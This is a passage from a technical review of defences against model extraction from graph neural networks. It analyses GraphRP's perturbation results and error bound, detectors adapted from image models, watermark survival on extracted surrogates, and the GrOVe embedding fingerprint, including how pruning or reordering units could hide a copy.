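The paper's headline result is that GraphRP lowers surrogate accuracy by up to 17% compared with earlier defences. None of its detailed results matches this figure exactly, but several are close. On MUTAG, for instance, surrogate accuracy is 73.4% with random perturbation and 60.3% with GraphRP, a relative drop of 18%.

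The attacker's choice of surrogate matters as much as the defence. On NCI1, an attacker with a stronger architecture reached 68.2% against GraphRP, more than the GraphSAGE attacker achieved with no defence. For clients, GraphRP adds only about 8% to computing time and lowers accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

#### The bound on the attacker's error

The paper also derives a lower limit on how much worse the surrogate's loss on the owner's task must be than the target's:

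$$\text{extra loss} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\,\tilde{\delta}^{\top} I\,\tilde{\delta}\right] - 2M \cdot \mathrm{TV}$$

The expectation is over the attacker's queries, and $\tilde{\delta}$ is the perturbation $\lambda\tanh(\delta)$. The Fisher information matrix $I$ measures how sharply the target's posterior changes when its embedding changes. TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the owner's graphs and the attacker's. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

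The bound explicitly assumes that the loss never exceeds a constant $M$, that the surrogate reproduces the distorted outputs perfectly, and that the perturbation is small enough for a second-order approximation. The proof also treats the target's loss as roughly zero, although the ENZYMES target misclassifies a third of its test graphs.

Even under these assumptions, the bound guarantees nothing in the case GraphRP is designed for, so the evidence for GraphRP has to come from its experiments. Suppose the gate works perfectly, with $\alpha = 0$ on all of the owner's graphs and $\alpha = 1$ on all attack queries. The two distributions then cannot overlap, so TV is 1 and the second term is $2M$. The first term approximates a KL divergence, which the first assumption limits to $M$, so the lower bound on the extra loss is no greater than $-M$. If the attacker's graphs instead follow the owner's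 distribution, TV and $\alpha$ are both 0, and so is the bound.

#### Attackers with ordinary graphs

GraphRP depends on attack queries looking unusual. In the paper's test on MUTAG, using a generator to imitate the structure of normal graphs raised surrogate accuracy only from 60.3% to 61.5%. However, the appendix lists accuracies of 50% to 57% for GraphSAGE surrogates in such attacks, lower than without imitation, and does not explain why. When the attacker mixed 10% of the owner's private data into the queries, accuracy rose to 63.6%, still well below the 81.7% against an undefended target.

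Neither test covers an attacker whose queries all resemble the owner's data. Such attackers are common in research on graph classification, where experiments usually give the attacker and the owner different parts of the same dataset. The paper reports that the gate wrongly treats fewer than 6% of normal graphs as suspicious, so at least 94% of this attacker's queries should get accurate answers. Better training of the gate cannot solve this, because GraphRP's answer depends only on the submitted graph and is the same whether an honest user or an attacker sends it.

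### Detectors adapted from image models

Zhao and colleagues adapted three defences for image classifiers to graphs. PRADA looks for clients whose queries have an unusual distribution. Adaptive misinformation gives misleading answers to inputs unlike the training data, and gradient redirection alters probabilities to misdirect the surrogate's training. The table shows clients' accuracy in percent. The label-only service is a useful reference because it never changes the predicted class.

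| Graph | Label-only service | PRADA | Adaptive misinformation | Gradient redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.6 | 40.2 | 41.0 | 79.8 |
| CiteSeer | 68.8 | 69.3 | 39.8 | 68.4 |
| PubMed | 78.2 | 78.0 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Photo | 95.5 | 87.0 | 46.3 | 66.6 |
| RomanEmpire | 42.7 | 19.7 | 22.5 | 42.5 |

PRADA cut accuracy on Cora to 40.2%, which would make the service useless to most clients, and only 43% of the labels on a set of marker inputs stayed correct. On six of the benchmark's ten graphs, it changed none of the marker labels, so it probably never reacted to ordinary queries there. An owner would therefore have to calibrate PRADA for each graph. Adaptive misinformation reduced accuracy on all ten graphs.

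These figures describe the adapted detectors and are not evidence that the originals fail on images. Zhao and colleagues conclude that graph services need detectors that reduce fidelity as much as these do, with much less harm to clients.

### Watermarks on the target and on the copy

To watermark a model, the owner trains it to give chosen, otherwise unlikely answers to a set of secret inputs. The owner can then test a suspect model by submitting those inputs and counting how many of the chosen answers it returns. A high count can support a legal claim against someone who sells a copy. The owner can't run this test if an attacker keeps the copy private and uses it to prepare other attacks.

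Zhao and colleagues tested four watermarks on target models and on the surrogate models that their twelve attacks extracted. The table shows the results on the Computers graph, in percent.

| Watermark | How the owner marks the target | Verified on target | Verified on surrogate | Median fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorWM | Gives a few training nodes a fixed feature pattern and a chosen class | 100 | 59.2 | 71.1 |
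| RandomWM | Adds a random graph with random features and classes to the training data | 100 | 14.7 | 85.3 |
| SurviveWM | Trains marked and ordinary inputs to have similar embeddings | 100 | 10.0 | 74.6 |
| ImperceptibleWM | Uses a trigger that is hard to notice | 100 | 0.0 | 84.3 |

Targets on Computers were unstable, but SurviveWM's result also holds on other graphs. Computers has ten classes, so random guessing would match 10% of the chosen answers. For nearly every attack, surrogates matched about 12% on Photo (eight classes), 7% on CS (fifteen), 20% on Physics (five) and 5.5% on RomanEmpire (eighteen). These rates are almost exactly what guessing would give, so no trace of the mark seems to remain.

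ImperceptibleWM was less consistent. On RomanEmpire, it survived all three runs of one attack.

BackdoorWM's 59.2% could still be good evidence. Its trigger covers 1% of the training nodes, which is ten nodes on Computers. If an independently trained model had a 10% chance of matching each answer, and the matches were independent of each other, it would match six or more of the ten only about once in 7,000 cases. But the trigger nodes share a pattern, so such a model might get most of them right together. The owner should measure how often independently trained models match the answers, which matters more than whether the suspect reaches 100%. On Cora, 1% of the 140 training nodes is a single node, so one match would prove very little.

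#### Why a good copy can lose the mark

A surrogate learns only from the answers to the attacker's queries. Suppose the owner of a linear GNN adds a third feature that is 0 on every ordinary node, and trains the target to predict class 2 whenever that feature is 1. The gradient for a weight in the surrogate is proportional to the feature it multiplies. If the attacker queries only ordinary nodes, the gradient for the third feature's weights is always 0, so those weights keep their random starting values. The surrogate can then agree with the target on every ordinary node, while its predictions for nodes where the third feature is 1 still depend on those random values.

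Real triggers often use features that ordinary nodes also have, so the attacker's queries affect some of the relevant weights. This may be why BackdoorWM partly survives. RandomWM's classes follow no pattern, so the target has to memorise them, and training on its answers about ordinary nodes does little to make the surrogate reproduce them. More queries do not necessarily help a watermark survive. On RomanEmpire, BackdoorWM's verification stayed between 0% and 5.9% across three query budgets and three types of output.

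#### The original authors' findings

The SurviveWM and BackdoorWM papers reported better results, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiments in similar set-ups. They say the SurviveWM paper reports that the mark was effective in more than 90% of trials, but that it measured this on the protected target. In their own version, tested on MSRC-9, a graph-classification dataset from that paper, the mark verified at 88.2% on the target and at a median of 5.9% on surrogates. Surrogates made with data-free attacks kept much more of the mark, at 41% to 47%. SurviveWM's training seems to link the mark to regions of the input space that only synthetic queries reach.

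The BackdoorWM paper reported that the watermark passes to a student model that has the same architecture as the target and is trained on the target's probabilities. The rerun partly confirmed this. The table gives median verification, in percent, over five runs.

| Graph | Target | Student |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 100 | 100 |
| Computers | 90 | 70 |
| Photo | 87.5 | 37.5 |
| CiteSeer | 100 | 0 |
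| RomanEmpire | 100 | 0 |

Two of the five Computers targets failed in training and gave every node the same class, which any student model would copy. The median without them is still 70%. Both sides can therefore be right, because the mark survives distillation on some graphs, but an owner cannot know in advance whether it will survive the thief's attack.

### Comparing the behaviour of two models

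A fingerprint uses behaviour that the target already has, so the owner does not need to change its training. The simplest kind is a list of the target's answers to selected queries. The benchmark includes one, Integrity, which was originally designed to check that a hosted model is still the right one. Surrogates matched an average of 48% of its answers on Computers and 51% on Photo. The target scores 100% because it is compared with itself. The surrogates' scores cannot be interpreted without knowing how often independent models match the same answers, which Zhao and colleagues do not report.

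#### How GrOVe compares embeddings

Waheed, Duddu and Asokan (2023), in *GROVE*, use embeddings as the fingerprint. Two GNNs trained separately on the same data usually arrange nodes along different axes, because they start from different random weights. A surrogate trained to reproduce the target's embeddings copies the axes as well. Their method, GrOVe, works in four steps:

1. A trusted verifier trains several surrogates of the target and several independent models.
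2. For each node in a verification set, the verifier squares the difference between the target's embedding and another model's, number by number. If node A's embeddings are (2, 1.5) and (2.3, 1.9), the result is (0.09, 0.16).
3. The verifier trains a small classifier on these vectors to distinguish surrogates from independent models.
4. The verifier computes the same vectors for the suspect model and declares it a copy if the classifier labels more than half of the nodes as similar.

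A plain threshold on the distance did not separate surrogates from independent models because their distances overlapped. The classifier labeled about 90% of nodes as similar for surrogates and about 10% for independent models.

Waheed and colleagues tested GrOVe on the six graphs that Shen and colleagues used. It identified every surrogate, whether or not the attacker knew the edges. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of independent models as surrogates on Amazon, 2.2% on ACM and at most 0.2% elsewhere. The test was demanding because the independent models were trained on the same data as the target.

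#### Attempts to hide a copy

A thief can alter a stolen model before anyone examines it. GrOVe still identified stolen models after all their weights were fine-tuned on new data, or after a second model was extracted from the first. The second extraction also reduced accuracy from 86% to 78% on Amazon. Pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, evaded the basic version of GrOVe on most graphs once it removed 30% to 40% of them. When the verifier added pruned surrogates to the classifier's training data, GrOVe detected nearly all copies with up to 40% of their weights removed. Pruning beyond that reduced the copy's accuracy by more than five points.

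These tests omit a simpler trick: the thief could reorder the units in the last hidden layer, and the head's weights to match, without changing any prediction. GrOVe compares embeddings number by number, so it would then compare unrelated numbers. Waheed and colleagues expect the verifier to look for extra layers that transform the embeddings, but reordering adds none. ADAGE's shuffling could accidentally cause the same problem, because a surrogate trained on shuffled embeddings would copy their order. The owner would have to compare the surrogate's embeddings with the shuffled version sent to the thief's account.

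#### What GrOVe needs, and what it misses

GrOVe requires model owners to register a timestamped cryptographic record of each model before deployment. This prevents someone from claiming a model that is older than their own, and prevents a thief from giving the verifier a different model. The verifier also needs embeddings from both models, so it must have access to their internals if the services return only classes. Preparing the comparison takes up to about three hours per target and is needed only in a dispute.

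Waheed and colleagues warn that GrOVe could miss copies with low fidelity. A surrogate trained only on labels could evade detection even with high fidelity, because nothing in its training makes its embeddings resemble the target's. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, GrOVe identified 74.0% of extracted surrogates and wrongly flagged 0.4% of independent models. They do not break the result down by attack, but most attacks in their benchmark train surrogates on labels or probabilities, which could explain the missed copies.

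Even a low rate of false accusations matters if an owner checks many models. If ten of 1,000 models were copies, these rates would lead to about seven correct accusations and four false ones. An owner would also need evidence such as records showing that the suspect had queried the service.
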